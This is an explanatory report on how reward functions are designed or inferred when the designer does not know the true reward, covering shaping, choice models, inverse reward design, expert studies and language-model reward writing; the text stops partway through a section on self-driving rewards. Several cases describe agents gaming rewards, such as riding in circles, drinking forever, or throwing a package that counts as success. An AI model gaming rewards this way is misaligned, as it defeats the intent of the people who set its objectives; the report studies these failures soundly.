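# Learning reward functions when the designer does not know the reward

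## What a reward function is and why a designer may not have one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Researchers have used this method to train backgammon and Go players, dialogue systems, and controllers for acrobatic helicopters. In each case a person or team, called the designer, first had to supply a reward function, which is the rule that turns what happens at each step into a number. The rules of backgammon provide one, since a win is good and a loss is bad. Most practical tasks come with no such rule, and a designer who guesses at one often gets an agent that earns a high score without behaving as intended. Reward learning methods address this problem by inferring the reward from what people do or from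 which of two results they prefer.

### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020) defines it by six components: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a horizon, which is the number of decisions the agent will make. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

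Take a robot vacuum cleaner. Its state is its position in the flat, its battery charge and the list of patches that are still dirty. Its actions are to move one patch in any direction or to return to the dock. The transition function covers such things as the chance that a wheel slips. A simple reward function gives 1 for every gram of dust the machine picks up. A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every state, for instance "go to the nearest dirty patch, but return to the dock when the battery falls below a fifth". Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions, and each trajectory has a return:

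return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ shrinks rewards that come later. Suppose the robot can either clean the hall, which yields 4 grams on each of the first two steps and none on the third, or drive to the kitchen, which yields nothing for two steps and then 10 grams. With γ = 0.9, the hall is worth 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6 and the kitchen 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so the kitchen is the better choice. With γ = 0.5, the hall is worth 6 and the kitchen 2.5, so the hall is better. Because the discount factor can change which room the robot should clean, it is as much a part of the task description as the rewards are.

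The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from following the policy from that state. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, and a standard Markov decision process always has at least one. Finding one may take enormous computation, but it requires no further information about what anybody wants, because the reward function must already specify that.

### Two senses of "unknown reward"

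When textbooks say that the reward is unknown in reinforcement learning, they mean that the agent starts out knowing neither the transition function nor the reward function and learns about both by acting. The vacuum cleaner learns where dust collects by driving around, but somebody has programmed its dust counter. Buffet and colleagues write that although the reward is supposedly unknown, "the system designer has to specify it". This report covers the harder problem, in which the designer does not know the correct reward function either.

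*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses two symbols to keep the matter straight. The designer's real preferences between outcomes are r\*, and the function that the agent optimises is a proxy, r̂. Because the preferences are complex and hard to specify exactly, r̂ only approximates r\*. (Whether a single number can always express what people want is a further question, which the case on cancer treatment takes up.)

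*RDA* (2026) states the designer's job formally. Given an instruction I in words or video, an environment E and a learning algorithm L, the designer must find the reward function R that maximises S(L(E, R), I), where S scores how well the trained behaviour fits the instruction. Under this definition, a reward function is judged only by the behaviour that results from training with it, so one that works in one environment, or with one learning algorithm, may fail with another. Somebody still has to supply S, so the definition helps only where people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can write a rule for it. This is common, and the methods in the later cases all depend on it.

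### Reasons a designer has no reward function

Driving illustrates most of the reasons a designer may not have a reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) remarks that the true reward for driving may be easy to state in English, perhaps as the driver's "personal happiness". But a reinforcement learning algorithm must be given happiness as a function of the state, meaning positions, speeds, and distances to other cars, and nobody knows how to write that function.

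A designer can instead build the reward from things a sensor can measure, called features and written φ. For driving, Abbeel and Ng list a safe following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. The simplest reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w · φ(s). The designer then has to choose weights that fix how many seconds of delay are worth one lane change, and how many lane changes are worth an extra half metre between the car and a pedestrian. Skilled drivers make these trade-offs all the time without ever having put numbers on them. Abbeel and Ng note that they can drive competently but do not believe they could write down a specific reward function for driving well.

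The list of features is too short. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, add fuel, wear on the vehicle, obedience to the law, the passengers' experience, pollution, and effects on cyclists and on whoever maintains the road. They also ask whose interests the weights should reflect, since passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators and people who live along the road want different things. The right balance may also change from one region to the next, so a designer might need many reward functions, or one that takes the context as an input. There is no accepted way to settle a dispute between two candidates. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure how well a reward function matches stakeholders' interests, and they report that engineers train an agent on each candidate and look at how it behaves.

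Abbeel and Ng described designers tweaking the reward by hand until they got the desired behaviour. Drawing on their own work with robots and conversations with engineers in industry, they called the difficulty of specifying a reward this way a significant barrier to wider use of reinforcement learning. Two decades later, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same loop as the common recourse. Designers write a proxy reward, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, edit the reward and repeat. The paper conjectures that this can produce a usable reward, but that it is slow and ad hoc and requires expertise in reinforcement learning that many people who know the task lack. Even experts working on a small grid world often end up with an invalid reward, as the next section describes.

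*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) is one attempt to make writing rewards by hand more systematic. The designer starts from stated objectives, derives measurable outcomes, selects reward terms to cover them, and then fits the weights by asking people which of two options they prefer. The method is meant to prevent three recurring failures: terms that count the same thing twice, rewards that an agent can collect in ways nobody intended (reward hacking), and weights that contradict people's preferences. Because the weights come from people's answers, the designer still learns part of the reward instead of writing it.

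The remaining reason is that a correct reward function can be too sparse to train on. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that is rewarded for avoiding accidents only at the end of a trip, and compares it to a course in which the final exam is the only graded work. The agent then has to work out which of thousands of earlier actions led to the result.

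How useful a reward signal is depends on how soon it comes. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes training an agent to balance a simulated bicycle with no signal except a punishment when it fell over. At each step the agent received the lean of the bicycle, how fast the lean was changing and accelerating, and the angle and angular velocity of the handlebars. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and could also shift its weight. If it steered a little left, a little right, back again and then fell, the punishment didn't show which move was at fault. Across 40 agents, the average agent fell about 500 times before it kept the bicycle up for 1,000 seconds.

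Randløv concluded from this that an agent could learn tasks no human knows how to solve, because the trainer only has to specify which states are good and which to avoid, not the right action in each situation. This holds up well for balancing. Anyone can define "fallen over", and a beginner falls almost at once. The longest ride in the first 151 attempts was seven metres, so the punishment always came soon after the mistake that caused it. Riding to a particular place is harder to learn this way, because a beginner who covers only seven metres will not reach a distant goal by chance and so will never receive a reward given only there.

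### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point. Randløv and Alstrøm attributed this to their reward function, which rewarded the half of each circle that led towards the goal and did not penalise the other half.

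They had tried reward shaping, which adds rewards that guide the learner through a task to the rewards that measure whether it was done. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the failure with a small example. Four positions lie in a row, with the goal after the last. Every move costs 1, except the final move into the goal, which earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each of the three forward moves between positions and leaves the final move at 100. Each of those forward moves now earns 2 and a backward move still costs 1, so going forward and back again earns a net 1. Going straight to the goal earns 3 × 2 + 100 = 106, once. With no discounting, going back and forth for long enough earns more than that, and it can continue forever.

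The repair is to charge for moving away exactly what the agent earned by moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, a potential, which works like height on a map, and replaces each reward r for a move from s to s′ with

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the example, let Φ be 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row. Forward moves still earn +2, but backward moves now earn −4, so moving forward and back earns −2 in total, the same as before shaping. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, makes the general point that no cycle through a sequence of states can produce a net benefit from the added rewards.

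Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In the discounted sum of these terms along a trajectory, the γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next. If the horizon is infinite, γ is below 1 and the potential Φ is bounded, only −Φ(s₁) remains, where s₁ is the starting state. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change.

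Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward can make a bad policy optimal. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this converse relies on the assumption that the transition dynamics are complete. Some other bonus may therefore be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer would have to show that it is.

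Choosing a good potential takes knowledge of the task. The ideal choice is the optimal value function V\*, the best return achievable from each state, but a designer who knew it would already have solved the problem. A rough estimate can be enough. In one of the grid worlds that Ng and colleagues used, each step cost 1 and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time, so they used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential. Wiewiora showed that for common algorithms such as Q-learning, which keep a running estimate of the value of each action, adding potential-based rewards has the same effect as adding Φ to the estimates before training begins. This helps explain why the method is safe, since the potential changes the agent's initial estimates of how good each state is without changing the goal.

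*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid, observes that most successful applications in robotics have used simpler, direct shaping rewards that lack the guarantee. Another way to deal with sparse feedback is curriculum learning, in which training moves from easier tasks to harder ones. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024) used it to train agents that keep a bicycle upright through slalom manoeuvres, lane changes and full circles.

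Potential-based shaping starts from a known reward r, so it can help a designer whose reward is correct but too sparse, but not one who cannot name the weights or whose stakeholders disagree. That designer needs information about r itself, and people are the obvious source.

### Treating what people do as noisy choices

To learn a reward from people one needs an assumption about how their behaviour depends on it. The crudest is that they always pick the best option. Real people slip, get distracted and misjudge, and under the crude assumption a single mistake can rule out the true reward for good. Most methods therefore use a softer rule, the Boltzmann choice model, which psychologists and economists also use. The probability of choosing option c from a set of options is

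P(c) = exp(β·v(c)) / Σ exp(β·v(c′)),

where v(c) is the value of the option, the sum runs over everything on offer, and β measures how reliably the person picks well.

Suppose two options have values 2 and 1, and β is 1. The person then chooses the better option with probability e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. This rises to 95% with β = 3 and falls to 50% with β = 0. Values of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the difference between the values matters. Doubling both values has the same effect as doubling β, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether a person cares a great deal about the options or chooses carefully.

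The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer rewards from choices. Suppose the designer believes that one option is worth 2 and the other 1, and that each is equally likely to be the better one. After one choice of the first option, the probability that it is better rises from 50% to 73%. After three such choices in a row, it is 95%, if the choices are independent. A later choice of the second option would lower that probability without invalidating the calculation.

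Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that this one formula covers far more than explicit choices. For each kind of behaviour, they ask what the person could have done instead and what robot behaviour each alternative corresponds to. For a comparison, the answers are plain because the person saw two trajectories and picked one. For a demonstration, the alternatives are all the other trajectories the person could have produced. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the act amounts to a comparison between what the robot was about to do and standing still.

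The most useful way to treat a hand-written reward here is as evidence about r\*, the reward the designer actually wants. The designer chose it from all the reward functions they might have written, and was more likely to choose one that leads to good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. It is therefore strong evidence about r\* in situations like those and weak evidence elsewhere. An agent that treats it this way stays uncertain about r\* in other situations and can be cautious there, whereas an agent that takes the formula literally would keep maximising it.

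Some kinds of evidence narrow down the reward more than others. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug, where three weights are unknown: those for staying off the rug, keeping the rug clean and reaching the goal. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, the answer gives information only about the rug. A demonstration gives information about all three weights, because the person could also have walked somewhere other than the goal. In their experiments, demonstrations were the best evidence to ask for early on, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons became better later, for fine-tuning the estimate.

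This generality requires somebody to guess the set of alternatives. In the numerical example, an option worth 2 had a 73% chance of being chosen over a single rival worth 1. Against ten rivals worth 1 each, its chance falls to 21%. What a choice implies about the reward therefore depends on what one believes the person was choosing from, and nobody observes that set when the person gives a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues concede that with a wrong model of the person, the robot may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

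People can also choose by a different standard from the one the model assumes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of someone who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to stay healthy, in which case a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream. The usual method for learning from comparisons assumes that people judge a stretch of behaviour only by the rewards within it, but people also consider where it leaves them. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose in this forward-looking way and compare single steps, the method learns the value function V\*, up to a constant, instead of the reward, even with unlimited data.

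Confusing means with ends can be disastrous. In Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, the agent waits in a common state with reward 0, passes through a way-station with reward −1, reaches a goal with a large reward M and then returns to the common state for another long wait. Suppose a learned reward is right everywhere except that it gives M/20 to the way-station. If the wait is long enough, the agent maximizes the learned reward by staying at the way-station forever. Its true average reward is then −1 per step, the lowest possible. V\* is also the ideal potential for shaping, so rewarding the agent for changes in V\* is harmless, but rewarding it for V\* itself can be ruinous. The proof covers only this small example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of the confusion to be too strict for real settings. But the same pattern appears in the bicycle example,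 where the agent was rewarded for heading towards the goal as if that were an end in itself.

The nine cases that follow draw on these kinds of evidence:

- reward functions that experts wrote by hand, for a grid world and for self-driving cars;
- behaviour that pursues an unknown reward, first as a mathematical problem, then in a pilot's helicopter flights and in the routes that drivers take;
- comparisons between two courses of treatment, two clips of a simulated robot or two answers from a chat assistant;
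- written criteria for grading medical answers.

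## Thirty experts write a reward for a small grid world

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people design a reward function this way for a task small enough that a computer can check whether the reward is right.

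### The task and the results

The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 grid with some walls. Food lies in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only while it isn't thirsty. At every step it has a 0.1 chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The goal is to be hungry for as few steps as possible.

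A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues write them in this order: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither. The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] gives 1 for every step without hunger, so it matches the goal exactly.

The 30 participants came from four US research universities. They counted as experts if they had done research with reinforcement learning or had passed a course that covered it in depth. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and talked aloud while working. Each earned $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

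To check a reward, Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for it directly and counted the steps that policy spends without hunger. They called the reward valid if this policy did as well as the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) were valid. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 (47%) were, although the task was to write a reward that works wherever the two are. The first 12 participants had struggled on the larger grid, so the researchers shrank it for the other 18, but eight of these still wrote rewards that failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

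Almost all participants (97%) shaped their rewards, for instance with a bonus for not being thirsty. They did not need to, because every available algorithm could learn the task from [0, 0, 1, 1].

### Why one agent never leaves the water

Participant P25 submitted the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. The numbers look reasonable one at a time:

| State | P25's reward | Reward that states the goal |
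|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | 0 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 | 0 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 | 1 |
| Neither | 1.0 | 1 |

Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the 4 × 4 grid. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.3 per step, or 60 over the whole episode. An agent that sets out for the food has a chance of 0.9⁹, about 39%, of arriving without thirst. If it does, the round trip goes roughly as follows:

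- nine steps to the food, hungry only: 9 × 0.3 = 2.7
- on average nine steps of eating before thirst strikes: 9 × 1.0 = 9
- the step on which thirst strikes: −0.35
- nine steps back, hungry and thirsty: −9
- one drink: 0.3

That makes 2.65 over 29 steps, or 0.09 per step, less than a third of what drinking earns. On the other 61% of trips, the agent becomes thirsty before it can eat and has to turn back. When these failed trips are included, going for food loses about 0.08 per step. The best policy under P25's reward is therefore to drink forever, as Booth and colleagues also found, so the agent never eats.

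This rough calculation ignores discounting and the 200-step limit, and it assumes that the agent turns back as soon as it is thirsty and that constant drinking prevents thirst. If the agent could become thirsty even while drinking, staying would still be better, earning about 0.17 per step. The distance to the food matters more. If the food were three steps away, fetching it would earn about 0.32 per step by the same calculation, roughly the same as drinking.

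Removing the 0.3 would not fix the reward. A successful nine-step trip would then earn −0.35 in total, while staying put would earn 0, because the agent still loses 9 for walking home thirsty. Another participant, P5, noticed this problem in their own reward and said that it penalised being hungry and thirsty too heavily, given the walk back to the water.

Booth and colleagues trace such errors to how people chose the numbers. Most participants (83%) rated how good each state is. P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, that avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger, and that being both is worst. But the agent maximises the sum of rewards over 200 steps, and a modest reward that it can collect at every step may outweigh a large one that it must travel for. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up. One of them, P23, warned that an agent with a positive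 reward for "hungry only" would stay at the water to keep collecting that reward, especially if being both hungry and thirsty had a negative reward. Yet P23's own reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], has this pattern and fails in the far layout.

These results come from one toy task and one-hour sessions, and people with weeks to spend might catch more of their mistakes. But real tasks have more numbers to set, and Booth and colleagues could count invalid rewards only because Hungry Thirsty has a known true metric. Where nobody can state the true metric, an invalid reward may go unnoticed.

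### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

A reward can also be valid but work badly for someone with a different learning set-up. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit to a set-up if it does better than some other reward in that set-up but worse across the wider range of algorithms and settings that people might use.

To see how common this is, they used Q-learning, a standard algorithm, to train agents on 5,196 different combinations of the four numbers, and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent without hunger throughout training. Then they changed one training setting and ranked the rewards again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau ranged from 0.04 to 0.12 between different discount factors and was 0.11 between two learning rates. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.12 means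 that two set-ups agree on which of two rewards is better only 56% of the time.

The discount factor is arguably an unfair test, since it helps to define the task, as the vacuum cleaner's choice between hall and kitchen showed. The learning rate affects only how fast the agent updates its estimates, yet the rankings were hardly more alike across learning rates than across discount factors.

Booth and colleagues also compared four algorithms, using 107 rewards that participants had written. The correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, though with so few rewards most of them are statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the most extreme case, the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. They had picked this case for its large gap, which shrank in 30 further runs to roughly 139,000 against 15,000.

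Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the close layout, 15 had overfitted by the study's measure. P20, for example, had tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN but submitted one that scored 1,031. The measure is easy to meet, however. It counts a participant as overfitting if any reward they discarded beats their final choice by 20,000 on any of three algorithms, which over 5,000 episodes is only four steps out of 200 per episode.

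Overfitting matters most when researchers compare algorithms. If they tuned the reward while using one algorithm, another may do worse only because the reward doesn't suit it. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting of the algorithm that helps it learn. In a related theoretical study of language models, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) find that the effect of an imperfect reward depends heavily on the initial policy and the learning algorithm. Some errors help by preventing training from stalling at mediocre outputs.

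### Reading a written reward as evidence

Eleven of the 30 participants wrote a reward that was valid in the close layout but not in the far one. Such a reward defines the task poorly, but it is still evidence of what its designer wanted in the close layout. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) had already used this idea to build a method that infers the true reward from the written one.

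Let w̃ be the feature weights that the designer wrote, w\* the weights of the true reward, and M̃ the training environment. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals of the trajectories that an agent produces in M̃ when it pursues w̃. The method assumes that

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w\* · φ̃).

This is the Boltzmann choice model again, with reward functions as the options. The term w\* · φ̃ is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward leads to, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the true weights are w is

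P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the agent's belief before seeing the written reward. Z(w) adds up exp(β w · φ̃) over every reward the designer could have written, each with its own φ̃. Without Z(w), the agent would favour weights that give a high value to every trajectory. Computing it exactly would require solving a planning problem for each possible reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. In one version, they pretend that the designer gave β demonstrations with feature totals φ̃ and apply inverse reinforcement learning to these.

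In the test environment, Lavaland, a robot has to reach a target across dirt and grass, and should stay off the grass where it can. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map also contains 5% lava, which the designer never thought of. Because the training map has no lava, the lava entry of φ̃ is zero for every reward the designer could have written. The lava weight therefore has no effect on exp(β w · φ̃) or on Z(w), and the agent's belief about lava does not change. A robot that takes the written reward literally treats lava as harmless, whereas one that uses the formula stays uncertain about it.

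The robot still has to act on that uncertainty. Suppose it considers lava weights of −10 and +10 equally likely. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises the expected reward will cross the lava if that shortens the route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a cautious planner instead. It draws a set of plausible weights w₁, w₂, … and chooses the trajectory that maximises

Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ · φ(sₜ),

so that each step counts at its worst plausible value. A lava square now counts as −10 and the robot goes around it. The worst case depends on where the zero point of each feature lies, which is usually arbitrary, so the planner needs a reference point. In their tests, the average features from the training map worked best.

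Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often the robot touched lava. When each type of ground had its own feature, the cautious robot reliably avoided lava that the literal one drove through. It also avoided lava when two sensors agreed during training but gave conflicting readings on lava, one matching grass and the other matching the target. The harder versions gave the robot only 50 raw measurements per square and no feature for lava. The method still worked well when the written reward was a linear function of these measurements. It did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and target, which could mistake lava for the target.

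No person wrote a reward in these experiments. The programs either drew one at random or used fixed values, such as 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the cautious robot avoids anything new, including a pot of gold, and that the true reward must be roughly linear in the features they chose. The method would not have helped five participants in Booth's study, because their rewards led to the wrong behaviour even in the close layout, which violates its central assumption. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, does not assume that the true reward is linear, but it still requires knowing which rewards the designer was choosing from.

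### A separate reward for each environment

Designers who test a reward in several environments often find that a change that fixes one breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let them write a separate reward for each environment and combined the results. If θ̃ᵢ is the reward written for environment Mᵢ, the probability of true weights θ is

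P(θ | θ̃₁, …, θ̃ₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(θ̃₁ | θ, M₁) · … · P(θ̃ₙ | θ, Mₙ),

where each factor has the same form as in inverse reward design. Multiplying them assumes that the designer writes each reward without regard to the others. In new environments the robot plans with the average of the resulting distribution, so unlike the cautious planner it takes no account of how uncertain it is.

Thirty online workers used sliders to set reward weights for five grid worlds, either with a separate reward for each or with one reward for all five. Another 60 did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Setting separate rewards cut the time by an average of 51% and raised ratings of ease by 85%. It also cut regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, by 70% in new environments. Part of the drop in regret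 could have come from the inference rather than from splitting up the work, but the separate rewards still did better when Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the single rewards.

In further experiments on grid worlds, the method had a clear advantage when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features, and little or none when each contained two or all five. It saved time with five environments but not significantly with three, seven or nine. In Hungry Thirsty all four numbers matter in every layout, so splitting the work by layout would probably have helped Booth's participants less. Ratner and colleagues also gave participants a target trajectory to reproduce, whereas a real designer first has to decide what good behaviour looks like.

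### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

A designer can also check a reward before training anything on it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask someone who knows the task to compare trajectories and then compute how the reward would rank the same pairs. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

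where P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts the pairs that only the reward ranks as equal, and Y₀ those that only the person does. It is a version of Kendall's tau, so 1 means full agreement and −1 the reverse.

In their example, a car receives a reward of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes the other time receives 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. The reward ranks this driver above a parked car, while most people would rank the parked car higher. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Potential-based shaping leaves σ unchanged as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

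The score would reveal the flaw in P25's reward if the ranked trajectories included one of endless drinking and one of fetching food from the far corner. It might not reveal the flaw if every trajectory came from the close layout, so Muslimani and colleagues recommend varied trajectories. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 such trajectories correlated closely with scores from 1,200.

They tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. A reward counted as better if it led to higher scores across three learning algorithms and many settings, which guards against overfitting. When participants saw only the reward values, they chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They reached 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when a chart of the rankings was added. However, the "expert" ranking came from the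 task's true metric, so the study did not account for the effort a person would need to produce a ranking or the errors they would make.

Choosing between two finished rewards is also much easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a craft must land between two flags. Six participants saw the coefficient after every change and five did not. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of test flights for the group that saw the coefficient and 20% for the group that did not. With groups this small, both averages are uncertain by about 20 percentage points. The work was still laborious, as participants changed the weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

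The same paper therefore lets a computer do the tuning. The coefficient moves in jumps as pairs change order, which makes it hard to optimise, so Muslimani and colleagues replace it with a smooth version, the average of

y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise, and α sets how sharply the function responds. Because tanh levels off, a comparison that the reward gets badly wrong stops pulling on the weights, which limits the damage from mistaken answers. From 148 comparisons by one person, this method learned Lunar Lander weights that led to a landing on the pad 70% of the time. The game's own hand-written reward reached 100%. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, however, agents with a learned reward for speed lapped the track in 270.7 seconds on average, against 276.0 with the existing reward. The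 comparisons there came from recorded lap times, not from people's judgement.

### Reward code written by language models

Language models can now carry out most of the trial-and-error loop. In *Eureka* (2023), a language model reads the simulator's source code and a task description, then writes several reward functions as code. The system trains an agent on each, picks the best by a given measure of success, and gives the model a summary of how the value of each part of the reward changed during training. The model then writes a new batch. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks. Many of Eureka's rewards had little in common with the human rewards they outperformed.

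Models nevertheless make some of the same mistakes as Booth's participants. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write rewards for small grid worlds in which an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One reward gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task about 5% of the time. As with P25's reward, the bonus looks harmless for a single step and is a problem only because the agent can collect it repeatedly.

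The models also shaped rewards where shaping hurt performance. In a grid world with lava, agents reached the goal 64% of the time with the plain task reward and 38% with Haiku's. But shaping helped on a harder task with a key and a door, where agents succeeded only 2% of the time without it. Haiku's first attempts raised this to 58% on average, though results varied enormously between attempts. Up to three rounds of revision raised it to 98%. In each round, the model saw the results of a short training run and warnings about common faults. A hand-written reward reached 100%.

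Better models and fuller instructions made much of this revision unnecessary. When the instructions included a complete description of the environment and a list of common faults, DeepSeek V4 Pro's first attempts led to 99.5% success on the same task and Claude Opus 5's to 91%. Revision still seemed to help Opus 5 on a second task, where success rose from 84% to 99.9%. However, none of the differences in this experiment was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

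Overfitting is also a risk. Eureka selects rewards by the success of agents trained with a particular algorithm, and Booth and colleagues found that this kind of selection favours rewards that suit one set-up. Wang and colleagues used only PPO and do not claim that their results hold for other algorithms.

The loop also depends on somebody supplying the measure of success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka can refine a reward but cannot define good performance. Wang and colleagues had this problem when they moved from grid worlds to simulated running and hopping. Their program warned of reward hacking whenever the reward was high and the success rate was low. The new tasks have no success signal, so the program always recorded a success rate of zero. The warning appeared in every round, and the model responded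 by deleting useful parts of its reward.

Some rewards fail even with a success signal. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026), which proposes a rival method, examined rewards for 20 tasks with robot hands and found that 10.4% of Eureka's rewards let the agent score highly while failing the task. A success signal can also be too coarse. In a test from *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot had to push a package gently to a target. Under Eureka's reward, it threw the package there, which counted as a success.

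Lee and colleagues' own system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to compare videos of the trained agent with the instruction. In one round, the robot moved the package by leaning on it with its torso. GPT-5 identified the weak contact between hands and package and rewrote the reward so that pushing forward earned nothing unless both hands touched the package. At one point the robot delivered the package every time but scored only 0.30 out of 1 for following the instruction. Further revisions raised that score to 0.68. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for following instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for the human-written rewards. RDA's success rate was slightly below Eureka's.

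This supervision takes a lot of compute, since each humanoid task took five rounds of eight candidate rewards, with a separate training run for each candidate. The final scores for following instructions also came from another language model, GPT-4.1, so any misreading of an instruction that it shares with GPT-5 would not lower them.

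## Reward functions published for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues tested reward functions that researchers had published for self-driving cars. Driving has no known correct answer like the one in Hungry Thirsty, so they used judgements that almost everyone shares, such as preferring that a car stay parked rather than set off and crash.

### Nineteen papers and eight checks

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They included all 13 they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues when they began, and six from respected venues closer to the car industry. They arbitrarily picked ten of the 19 for close study and wrote to the researchers for missing details. Only one of the ten papers had fully stated its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a drive.

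They then developed eight yes-or-no checks. A "yes" to any of the first four means the reward function has a fault, and a "yes" to any of the last four is a warning.

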